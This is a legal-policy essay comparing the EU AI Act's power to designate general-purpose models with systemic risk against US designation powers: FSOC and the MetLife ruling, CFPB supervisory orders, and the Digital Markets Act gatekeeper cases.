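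The European Commission's power to designate models is broader than one based on capability alone because it also covers a model's reach. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, so the Commission could arguably designate a model with middling capabilities because many European firms use it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes designation as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and it lists the number of users as an example criterion. A fault in a widely used model would affect more people, but widespread use is weak evidence that someone could use the model to build a weapon.

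The two user criteria also work badly for open-weight models. They count registered users, and a business that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers doesn't register with Z.ai. Thousands of European companies could be using an open model whose developer has only a few hundred registered customers.

None of the seven criteria directly covers danger. The Commission can consider evaluations of cyberattack and weapons skills under (e), but it doesn't have to assess them separately from general ability. For a model like Kimi K3, which was much stronger in general than at hacking, an overall assessment could lead to a designation that provides little information about the risks its developer must then reduce.

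### Reassessment, hearings and the courts

A provider must wait six months after a designation decision before asking the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it can choose whether to reassess and has no deadline for doing so. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

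Because reassessment requires new reasons, a provider can't use it to argue that the Commission was wrong in the first place, but it can argue that the frontier has advanced. If the Commission had designated V3 in January 2025 for matching GPT-4o, DeepSeek could have pointed to several newer and better models by July 2025. It would have had a good case if the standard is equivalence to the most advanced models. If the standard is equivalence to any model above 10^25 FLOP, V3 would qualify more or less indefinitely. Designations have no expiry date, and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to review them on its own initiative.

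Article 52 lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under the Annex XIII criteria. A provider whose rebuttal failed has no such right, although its model also becomes outdated.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list publicly labels a designated company's model as having systemic risk, and it would be the simplest way for outsiders to find out whether the Commission uses its power to designate.

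Whether a provider has a right to a hearing before designation has to be worked out from several laws. Article 94 of the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a product-safety law. Article 18 requires an authority to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it acts. However, Article 18 concerns measures against companies that sell products, and it isn't obvious that classifying a model is a measure of that kind. A provider could also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles everyone to a hearing before an EU body takes an individual decision that adversely affects them. I think a designation made without any hearing would be hard to defend in court. Even so, a provider can't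 tell in advance how long it will have, what documents it will see or whether it can comment on test results.

The company can challenge a designation before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission got the facts and the law right, but on complex technical assessments they usually intervene only for a manifest error. With seven unweighted criteria, that standard gives the Commission wide discretion. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court grants interim relief, and cases are slow compared with the life of a model. When TikTok's owner, ByteDance, contested its designation under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large platforms, the General Court refused interim relief and took eight months to dismiss the case, even on a fast track.

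Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a designation and gives the provider no grace period before the extra duties begin. It leaves unclear whether a designation carries over when the provider releases a new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly answer this by treating whatever a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1 update would then be a single model, and designating V3 would have covered all three. A successor with its own pre-training run would need a new decision.

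### What the Commission has done so far

There is no public record of the Commission designating any model below 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires, and its page on the article does not link to one. Its page on the scientific panel, last updated on November 5, 2026, describes the panel's tasks and an October 9 special meeting on loss of control, monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI), but mentions no qualified alert. This is weaker evidence than the lack of any recorded designation, because the panel sends alerts to the AI Office through a secure channel and the Commission might not announce one it was still examining.

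Article 52 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until a year later. It appointed the panel on June 1, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the panel could issue alerts. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. V3 and R1 are in that group, so the best-known sub-threshold models were among the least urgent to designate.

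The low threshold is probably the other main reason, as there may be few models below 10^25 that match the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1 had already passed that level in 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are very likely far above it. Even Kimi K3 seems to exceed it on the lower estimate of its compute. If so, the Commission can rely on the presumption for K3. Where it can't establish the figure, it can still designate the model using the other criteria.

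The Commission would have much more reason to use its designation power, which it has never used, if it raised the threshold. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and its page on the obligations describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review". Its 2024 explanation also left open the possibility of adding further thresholds. If it adopted the American figure of 10^26, a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 would be covered only by an individual decision. The possibility of a change is also a reason to delay designations, since one made just beforehand might rest on a comparison with models that the new threshold would no longer cover automatically.

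The Commission has started with requests for information instead. It sent its first formal ones on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and went to companies the Commission hasn't named. A Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed that these companies included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content. The Commission is using the requests to check whether providers are meeting existing duties. They could also reveal a model that deserves designation, but companies outside the systemic-risk category aren't required to evaluate their models for such risks, so they may have little relevant information to provide.

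The 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the designation power. The official text as of July 27, 2026 marks amended passages, and none are in Articles 51 and 52, which cover designation. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate certain sexual images.

The implementing regulation of July 2026 is more relevant to designation but does not address it either. It covers the Commission's evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. A company facing a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, and can see the documents the findings rely on. Outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly everything else in the file. The general rule on time limits might help a designated provider. Whenever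 the Commission sets a deadline under the AI Act, it must consider the company's right to be heard, and it may extend the deadline on a reasoned request.

The gap may not be deliberate, because the Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act that empower it to make rules on evaluations and fines, and Article 52 contains no similar provision. Still, it is odd that a designated company gets a detailed procedure if the Commission later fines it for breaching the extra duties, but very little written procedure when the Commission decides to impose those duties.

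Under the regulation, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings if it sees a serious risk and finds, on a first look, that a provider has broken the Act. These measures include keeping a model off the market. This power applies to all providers of general-purpose models, but a designated provider has many more duties it could appear to have broken.

### Gatekeepers below the thresholds

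The Commission has more experience with a similar power in competition policy. The Digital Markets Act restricts "gatekeepers", large companies that run platforms such as app stores, search engines and operating systems. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the platform has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can submit a rebuttal under a provision worded almost the same as the one the AI Act later used for models.

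Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a company that does not meet these thresholds. The Commission must first carry out a market investigation and show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its platform is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. It must aim to issue preliminary findings within six months, which the company can answer, and a decision within twelve. The AI Act's drafters copied the Digital Markets Act's rebuttal procedure but not its requirement for a market investigation.

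The Commission has used Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act against Apple. In September 2023 it opened an investigation into iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold. It designated iPadOS in April 2024, after finding that business users exceeded their threshold elevenfold, that end users were close to theirs, and that both groups were locked in. The case is a good example of designation below a threshold because iPadOS fell slightly short on only one measure, and the Commission could explain why that shortfall didn't matter.

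In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, neither of which met the thresholds. These cases are harder because user counts are a poor fit for cloud computing, where a single customer may be a bank with millions of customers of its own. As with training compute, the legal threshold measures the wrong thing for some of the companies it is supposed to cover. The Commission aimed to finish the investigations in about twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026.

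A year-long investigation is tolerable for a cloud business that will still be dominant when it ends. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 within months of its release, so such an investigation would finish after the model had stopped mattering, and even the eight months that iPadOS took would be too long. The duty to send preliminary findings would suit AI models better than the timetable, since a company could answer test results in weeks. The Digital Markets Act also requires the Commission to review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years, whether or not the company asks. The AI Act does not guarantee designated models such a review, even though a model's place at the frontier is far less durable than Apple's in tablets.

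## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife

Since 2010, Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, has allowed the Financial Stability Oversight Council to put individual nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The written procedure for doing so is much more detailed than the one in Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and most of its other voting members run federal financial regulators. The Council has designated four companies, none of them since 2014, and all four designations have ended. The life insurer MetLife ended its designation by suing, and the ruling in its case matters to any American agency that wants to designate an AI model.

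### Why Congress wanted to single out companies

In 2008 the Federal Reserve supervised companies that owned banks, but some of the worst trouble started at other companies. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and couldn't meet its obligations. The government rescued it that September because so many banks were relying on it. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) quotes the Council's explanation that distress at certain nonbank companies had "contributed to a broad seizing up of financial markets."

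Congress automatically applied stricter standards to any bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold it raised to $250 billion in 2018. It set no threshold for nonbanks and asked the Council to judge them one at a time, because nonbanks with the same amount of assets can carry very different risks. A life insurer with $50 billion in bonds can usually wait out a bad market because most of its customers can't demand their money at once, while a lender that borrows $50 billion overnight may fail within a week.

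The parallel with AI is inexact because the bank threshold never applied to nonbanks, whereas the compute threshold does apply to AI models, and some fall below it. But Congress wanted the power to designate nonbanks for the same reason an agency might want to designate those models, which is that size alone is a poor measure of danger.

### The standards and procedure in section 113

The Council can designate a company under section 113 only if it is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, meaning that those activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. The Council therefore couldn't designate an AI developer, however concerned it was.

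The Council can designate an eligible company on either of two grounds. Under what I will call the distress standard, it must find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten U.S. financial stability. Under the scale standard, it must find that the company's nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy.

Justia's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011) reproduces section 113, which lists ten factors the Council must consider. They include the company's leverage (how much it borrows relative to its own capital), its reliance on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender and the extent to which another regulator already supervises it. An eleventh entry covers "any other risk-related factors that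 the Council deems appropriate", a phrase that was important in court. Like Annex XIII of the AI Act, section 113 does not assign weights to its factors.

The Council can designate a company only if at least two-thirds of its serving voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, vote to do so. That is seven votes when all ten seats are filled. Releasing a company takes the same vote, including the Secretary's, so four members of a full council, or the Secretary alone, can keep a designation in place even if everyone else thinks it is out of date.

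The Council must send the company a written notice of the proposed designation with its reasons, and consult the company's existing regulator before deciding. In an emergency, it can vote by the same two-thirds majority to skip the notice and hold the hearing after the designation.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before any decision, with reasons | Within 24 hours of the vote to skip the ordinary steps |
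| Company requests a hearing | Within 30 days of the notice | Within 10 days of the notice |
| Hearing | Within 30 days of the request | Within 15 days of the request |
| Final decision | Within 60 days of the hearing | Within 30 days of the hearing |
| Longest possible total | 120 days | 55 days |

The company makes its case in writing unless the Council chooses to hear it in person. It still has a fixed time to answer the Council's stated reasons for designation before its status changes, an opportunity that a provider designated below the EU's compute threshold can't count on.

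At least once a year, the Council must re-evaluate each designation and release the company if it no longer meets either standard. The company can also sue within 30 days of the final decision. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the Council considered the relevant factors and explained its decision. The court can only dismiss the case or rescind the designation. Courts reviewing other agencies sometimes leave a decision in force while the agency writes better reasons, but section 113 doesn't provide for that.

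Two less prominent parts of section 113 would be useful in an AI law. If a company has organized itself to evade the law, the Council can designate its financial activities and leave the rest of its business unsupervised. To do this, the Council must find that those activities *would* threaten financial stability, a higher standard than the usual *could*, and report its reasons to Congress. A similar clause could cover a developer that splits a training run between affiliates to stay under 10^26 operations. For foreign companies, the Council looks at their American business and must consider whether a comparable authority in their home country already supervises them. An AI agency could likewise count a developer's existing reports to the EU's AI Office in its favor.

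### Screening under the 2012 guidance

The Council published its procedure in April 2012, after three rounds of public notice. It defined a threat to financial stability as damage to financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It also described three ways one company's distress could spread. Other firms might lose money they had lent to or invested in the company, the company might have to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone, or it might stop providing a service that nobody else could replace.

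In Stage 1 of the screening, the Council applied the same numerical thresholds to a broad group of nonbanks, using public and regulatory data. A company advanced if it had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt or $15 of assets for each dollar of capital. In Stage 2, the Council's staff analyzed and ranked the remaining companies, mostly using data that regulators already had. The Council did not tell a company that it was under scrutiny or invite it to submit evidence until Stage 3, the in-depth review.

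The Stage 1 figures decided which companies the Council would examine. Unlike a compute trigger, they didn't bring any company under the extra duties by themselves. An AI agency could copy the idea by announcing that it won't consider models below a certain amount of compute or a certain score on a named test. This would remove much of the uncertainty that designation by order creates for developers below the cutoff. The cutoff would have to be low, since one at 10^25 FLOP would have excluded DeepSeek-V3, while one at 10^24 would have kept it eligible for review.

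### Four designations and four releases

Paul, Weiss, a law firm, notes that only MetLife went to court over its designation.

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, at the company's request |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

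GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the clearest case of a company winning release from designation by changing its business. According to A&O Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016), one of the Council's main concerns in 2013 was the company's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial firms that can stop lending at any time. ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) reports that GE Capital then sold more than $150 billion of its business. The company also changed how it funded itself and reorganized. It asked for release on March 31, 2016, and the Council agreed unanimously three months later. FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* records that Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation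 "a two-way process".

GE also had commercial reasons to leave lending, so the designation probably wasn't the only cause. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, asked at the time whether another company would have to make changes as large as GE's to be released. AIG had also shrunk a great deal since the crisis, but Prudential's assets had grown between 2013 and 2018, and the Council released it anyway. By then the Council had new members, who judged similar facts differently.

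An AI developer has fewer ways to get a designation lifted than GE Capital, which could sell its loans. A developer can't make a released model less capable or recall open weights. The most likely reason for lifting a designation is that newer models have overtaken the designated one, which will usually happen without the developer doing anything.

The GE case also shows how a designation could cover new versions of a model. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016), the original designation named General Electric Capital Corporation, and GE Capital became subject to it as that company's successor. An AI law could include a similar rule, so that an order naming Kimi K3 would also cover K3.1 Pro. The agency would need a way to tell a successor from an unrelated model, which is harder than tracing a company's assets.

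MetLife's designation took 17 months, and the statutory deadlines in section 113 covered only the last three and a half. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company had reached Stage 3. Council staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times over the following year, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council proposed the designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 for it on December 18.

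### What the judge found wrong

MetLife first argued that it wasn't eligible for designation, because more than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were foreign and, on its reading of the law, foreign insurance didn't count as a financial activity. The Council pointed out that MetLife had certified the opposite in 2000, when it wanted a favorable status from the Federal Reserve, and Collyer sided with the Council. AI developers would probably have similar trouble denying that a model is general-purpose after advertising it that way.

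Collyer sided with MetLife on the designation itself. Her main objection was that the Council had departed from its 2012 guidance without admitting it. The guidance sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes) measured how far a company's distress would spread, and the other three (leverage, short-term funding and a lack of existing supervision) measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council used all six to judge how far distress would spread and never assessed how vulnerable MetLife was.

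The Council's lawyers replied that the same weaknesses, such as heavy debts, make a company more likely to fail and make its failure more harmful. They also argued that section 113 doesn't require the Council to calculate the probability of failure, and that such a requirement would be "falsely precise". On the statute alone, I think the Council had the better argument. The distress standard concerns the consequences of a company's distress, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a large insurer will fail.

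Collyer relied on *FCC v. Fox Television* and did not decide that the statute required an assessment of vulnerability. In that 2009 case, the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. The Council insisted that it had changed nothing, so it offered no reasons for a change.

Collyer also found that the Council had assumed the economic damage it needed to demonstrate. It had added up what other firms stood to lose, such as the $30.6 billion that investors held in one type of MetLife-backed security, and concluded that these firms "could sustain losses". It didn't estimate how large the losses would be, which firms would have to sell assets or how this would harm the wider economy. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The Council also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, arguing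 that creditors who sold the collateral quickly would push down prices. That is a reasonable worry, but the Council hadn't estimated the fall in prices either.

The Council argued that panics can start from small losses spread across many firms, each of which then sells to protect itself. Forecasts of such events are bound to be rough, and a court that insisted on good ones could make the designation power unusable. Collyer replied that the Council had made no forecast at all. She also noted that its analysis fit the scale standard, under which interconnectedness alone may be enough for designation, but the Council had relied only on the distress standard.

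Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company claimed that the cost would be billions of dollars and would weaken it, the opposite of what Congress wanted. Collyer applied *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency the year before for ignoring an estimated $9.6 billion a year in costs when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate", in the catch-all entry on its list of factors.

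This seems to me the weakest part of the ruling. In section 113, "appropriate" describes the "risk-related factors" that the Council may add to the list, and a company's compliance costs are not obviously a risk. Collyer counted them as a risk because heavy costs could make MetLife more vulnerable to distress, an argument the Council had never answered. The Council also argued that section 113 does not require it to consider costs, since other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require cost-benefit analysis. Collyer replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same inference in *Michigan*. The Council also could not have calculated the costs precisely, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers. Collyer had a better answer to this point, which was that the Council had treated cost as irrelevant rather than putting the question off until it knew more.

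Lew publicly criticized the decision, saying it contradicted lessons of the financial crisis, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2016) that was hostile to him. The piece correctly pointed out that Collyer never decided whether MetLife was a threat. She found only that the Council hadn't properly shown that it was.

The Treasury announced an appeal on April 7, 2016. The law firm Dechert expected the decision to come after a new administration had replaced the Council's members. The appeal instead ended without a decision, in a settlement that Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* dates to January 2018, a year into the Trump administration. Collyer's ruling therefore stands, but as the opinion of a single trial judge it doesn't bind other courts. No appeals court has decided whether the Council has to weigh costs.

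### Which faults would matter for an AI model

An agency that designated an AI model could easily repeat the Council's mistake over its guidance, because the duty to explain a change of policy applies to federal agencies generally. Suppose the agency had announced that it would judge hacking skill on private tests, and then designated Kimi K3 because it ranked high on a public index of general intelligence. A court would probably rescind the designation unless the agency had acknowledged the change and given reasons for it. Calling the announcement "guidance" wouldn't help, since Collyer noted that the duty also covers interpretive rules. AI evaluators replace their benchmarks often, so an AI agency would be tempted to depart from its published methods more often than the Council was. A few paragraphs in the decision explaining the change would usually be enough to meet the duty.

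How serious a fault it is to assume damage depends on what the statute requires the agency to find. If the agency must find that a model could cause a catastrophe, a test score is much like the Council's list of exposures. An agency that relied on K3's one complete network attack would still have to explain how that skill could cause harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. If the agency only has to find that a model is as capable as the covered ones, it can compare test results without predicting harm. This is a good reason to write the standard in terms of capability.

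The dispute over collateral also has an equivalent in AI. An agency that tests a model with its safeguards switched off is measuring gross exposure, and the developer will answer that nobody outside the company can use the model that way. That objection matters only if the statute is about risk rather than capability. The agency would then have to account for the safeguards, though for an open-weight model it can reply that users can remove them.

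The cost objection threatens an AI agency less. Reporting costs much less than holding extra capital, and the agency can estimate the cost in advance if the statute itself sets out the duties. Collyer's reason for treating cost as a risk also doesn't apply, because filing reports doesn't make a model more dangerous. A court might still read a word like "appropriate" as requiring the agency to consider cost, so the legislature should state whether the agency must do so.

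An AI agency would be in a weaker position than the Council in one respect. The Council asked Collyer to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. An agency can no longer count on a judge to accept its reasonable reading of words like "equivalent capability".

### Three changes of guidance under one statute

Congress hasn't changed the standards in section 113 since 2010, but the Financial Stability Oversight Council has applied them differently under each administration. The Council's March 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, describes most of this history.

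| | 2012 (Obama) | 2019 (Trump) | 2023 (Biden) | 2026 proposal (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address risky activities across the market before designating a company | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designating | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess the likelihood of distress | In the guidance, but not done for MetLife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |
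| Time to fix the problem before designation | No set period | No set period | No set period | Generally 180 days |

The 2019 guidance adopted most of what MetLife had asked for. It also prioritized what the Council calls an activities-based approach. If several companies were doing something risky, the Council would ask their existing regulators to deal with the activity, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. The Council expected to make designations only "in rare instances". The guidance also cut the screening from three stages to two by dropping the numerical stage, so companies lost a clear line below which they were safe.

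In 2023 the Council removed the priority for activities, the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likelihood. It removed the priority for activities because it wanted to be able to respond to threats from any source. Collyer had objected to this kind of reversal, but the Council made this one openly and after public comment.

The 2026 proposal would bring back the 2019 approach with some additions. If the Council's first review found a potential threat, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to deal with the problem within 180 days. Council members call this the "off-ramp". In effect, a company could do what GE Capital did without being designated first. The Council would also notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask how the regulator planned to respond, but the Council's recommendations would not be binding.

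The proposal also addresses how to estimate costs before the Federal Reserve has written any standards. For companies with mostly bank-like business, the Council could use the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in. The Council would also consider what could push a company into distress during a weak economy, but it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

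A more political addition would have the Council consider obstacles to economic growth as possible risks to financial stability. These could include regulation that imposes "undue burdens", so the Council, which Congress created to bring more companies under supervision, could treat supervision itself as a risk. Similarly, if an AI statute required only that designating a model be "appropriate", an administration worried about competition with China could add innovation to the criteria, and the next administration could remove it.

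The arguments for addressing risky activities before designating companies are better than this history might suggest. If the Council designates one company but not its rivals, customers may switch to the rivals because of the rules rather than quality or price, and the risky business may move with them. A general rule avoids both problems. The proposal acknowledges that this approach can delay action and may be less targeted than designation.

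For AI models, the equivalent would be to change the compute threshold or the definition of a covered model by rulemaking before naming any one developer. This would work less well for AI because the Council can turn to bank, securities and insurance regulators, whereas a frontier AI agency may be the only body with authority over the model in question. The delay would also be more serious. The 180 days for fixing the problem and the full 120 days for notice, hearing and decision add up to about ten months, not counting the in-depth review, and Kimi K3 had a successor in less time than that.

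The Council voted unanimously on March 25, 2026 to publish the proposal, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026). The U.S. Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026) of the July 15 meeting records that the Council heard a summary of the public comments and was still working toward a final version. On September 29 the Council approved its budget and the minutes of its previous meeting. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance at that meeting, so there is no sign that the Council had finalized the proposal by then. The 2023 guidance applies until it does.

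Guidance of this kind is easier to change than a statute, but the Council has made its guidance harder to change than it had to. Under a rule it adopted in March 2019, it must give notice and take public comments before amending or rescinding the guidance. In the 2026 text, the Council also acknowledges that it would have to give reasons for departing from the published process, citing *Fox Television*. These commitments protect companies from surprise, but a new administration could still reverse the policy if it were willing to take some months to do so.

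### Heavy supervision and lighter reporting

Policy changes in either direction have had little visible effect on how often the Council uses section 113. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024. The Council's committee on designations didn't meet once in that time, although its charter calls for quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Most of the period fell under the 2019 guidance, but the last eight months came after the Biden administration had loosened it.

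The audit gives limited evidence on whether the power works. The inspectors general declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient, because the Council was about to replace it. They found no fault with the Council's efforts, since other committees were monitoring risks and the member agencies thought the process adequate. They suggested only that the committee be required to meet when a company is under in-depth review. The audit didn't test whether any company deserved designation in those years, and possibly none did.

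The Council seems to expect little activity. Its 2026 proposal estimates the annual reporting burden of the whole process at 20 hours, based on one company. MetLife submitted 21,000 pages during its review, which suggests that an actual case would take longer.

Both sides fought hard over MetLife partly because of the rules that follow designation. The Federal Reserve must set capital, liquidity and risk-management requirements for a designated company, and limit its borrowing and its exposure to any one counterparty. The company must also write a plan for its own orderly failure. These standards affect what the company can sell and how much profit it makes, and the Federal Reserve can add others after designation.

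A reporting duty like SB 53's requires much less than MetLife's designation did, and the developer of a designated model could go on selling it as before. The developer would have less reason to sue, and the agency could justify a shorter procedure than MetLife's. The developer might still lose some customers because of the public label.

The comparison holds only while the duties stay light. When the Council designated MetLife, neither the Council nor the company knew what the Federal Reserve would require. If an AI agency could likewise add duties for models it had already designated, developers would have reason to fight every designation as hard as MetLife did. A legislature that wants a quick designation procedure should therefore set the duties in the statute.

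## Two American powers to reach below a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it a designation power with much lighter consequences than the Financial Stability Oversight Council's. The Bureau can order a lender or payment company of any size into supervision because of how it treats its customers. The Clean Water Act gives regulators a similar power over farms. Under both laws, regulators set numerical thresholds in advance but can also designate a business that falls below them.

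### Whom the Bureau can supervise

The Bureau supervises companies by requiring reports and sending examiners. Dodd-Frank covers mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In other markets the Bureau covers only "larger participants", which it defines by rule. For example, a debt collector qualifies with more than $10 million in annual receipts, and a car lender with at least 10,000 loans and leases a year. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026), the Bureau planned to propose new size tests for debt collection, car lending and two other markets in September 2026.

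Section 1024(a)(1)(C) of the Act lets the Bureau supervise any nonbank consumer finance company, even one below these thresholds, if it has "reasonable cause to determine" that the company's conduct poses risks to consumers. The Bureau can base that determination on complaints it received from customers or on information from any other source.

The power also covers markets for which the Bureau never set a threshold. Its first public order named World Acceptance, a lender with over 1,000 branches, more than 600,000 outstanding loans and nearly $1.4 billion owed to it. World Acceptance was large, but the Bureau had no larger-participant rule for installment lenders. An AI agency would face a similar gap with a model like MegaSyn, which falls outside the usual definitions because it is specialized.

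### From notice to release

The current procedure comes from the CFPB's *Procedures for Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025), which mostly restored a 2013 version.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Staff send a notice with their reasons, a summary of the evidence and a consent agreement ready to sign | None |
| The company responds in writing, with all its evidence | 30 days after the notice |
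| Staff may reply | 21 days after the response |
| A second official recommends a decision, after hearing the company by phone, by video or in person if it asked for that | 45 days after the response, or 90 days after the notice if the company asked to be heard |
| The Director decides | 45 days after the recommendation |

The Bureau's process should take about 120 days, or 135 with an oral response. The Council's ordinary procedure also takes up to 120 days after its notice, so the Bureau's nominal timeline is no shorter. But the Bureau's process is easier for it to carry out, because the company can't demand documents or call witnesses and the Bureau has much less to prove. A company that leaves an argument out of its written response also loses the right to raise it later, even in court.

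Some of the protections would transfer easily to an AI law. The staff who built the case can't advise the Director on the decision, and the company sees both the second official's recommendation and the final reasons. The deadlines protect the company less, because officials can extend them and the company gets no rights from them under the rule.

A company can instead sign the consent agreement at any point. It admits nothing by signing, and the agreement can set an end date, but the company gives up the right to challenge it in court. A company that contests and loses can ask for release after two years and then once a year, and the Director must answer within 90 days. An AI model can fall behind the frontier within months, so a two-year wait would be far too long.

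### The World Acceptance order

Congress granted the power in 2010, and the Bureau wrote procedures for it in 2013. The law firm Sidley (2024) describes the authority as dormant until 2022, when the Bureau announced that it would start using it. The first proceedings began in 2023, according to RegReport's *Final, procedural rule aims to streamline process for designations of nonbanks* (2024).

The Bureau sent its notice to World Acceptance on March 10, 2023. The company responded in writing in April and orally in May. The Director, Rohit Chopra, then told his staff to file more analysis and copies of the complaints they relied on, and gave the company a chance to reply. He issued the order on November 30, almost nine months after the notice, which is about twice as long as the timetable suggests.

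In the CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2023), Chopra argued that "reasonable cause" requires less than the usual civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. He reasoned that Congress could set a low bar because designation only allows the Bureau to ask for reports and conduct examinations. It carries no fine, adds no other legal duties and doesn't mean that the company broke any law. This is the clearest official argument for using light procedures when the consequences are light. It is incomplete because examiners who find violations can refer them for enforcement, although the Bureau says that most supervisory work doesn't end that way.

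World Acceptance objected that the complaints were unverified, that it received about as many as other lenders, and that the Bureau had ignored how the company resolved them. Chopra replied that the statute allows designation on complaints alone and doesn't require an unusual number of them. The important factor was their seriousness, and the company had not disputed the relevant ones in its last brief. He added that supervision would let the Bureau settle any factual disputes.

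That last reply shows that the Bureau uses designation to find out what is going on at a company, so it can't be expected to know everything beforehand. An AI agency with only benchmark scores and customer reports about a closed model would be in the same position. Designating on limited information is defensible when the duties consist of answering questions, but it would be hard to defend if designation brought anything like the Federal Reserve's capital requirements.

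### Google's suit and the two withdrawals

The second public order named Google Payment Corp., which had offered a service for sending money between individuals. The Bureau dated the order November 8, 2024 and published it in December. Google sued in federal court on the day of publication, arguing that it had already closed the service in the United States and that the Bureau was relying on a small number of unsubstantiated complaints.

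The statute's text favored the Bureau, because it covers a company that "is engaging, or has engaged" in risky conduct. Google had the better practical argument, since examining a service that no longer exists protects few people. An AI developer could make the same argument if an agency designated a model the developer had already replaced.

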